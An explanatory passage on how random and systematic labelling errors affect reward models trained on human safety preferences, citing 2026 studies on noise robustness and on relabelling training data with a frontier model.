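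Safety labels may be fairly robust to random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models, which score replies, on human preference ratings. The model picked the better reply in 88.5% of safety comparisons when 25% of the ratings were randomised, and in 87.8% when 50% were. Those test pairs probably have clearer answers than borderline cases. The paper also found that shifting all the ratings by the same amount, a systematic error, did little harm. Errors matter when they lead the model to score the worse reply higher.

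Earlier examples showed that human errors are often systematic, but *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that much research on training treats label errors as purely random. A safety team should therefore be cautious about results from experiments that only flip labels at random.

Correcting training labels can raise a system's scores without any other change to the system. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a frontier model to relabel the training data for three older systems that identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. After retraining, the systems scored several points higher on test sets that hadn't been relabelled. A team that does this with safety labels has to make sure that the relabelling model doesn't repeat the original labellers' misunderstanding.
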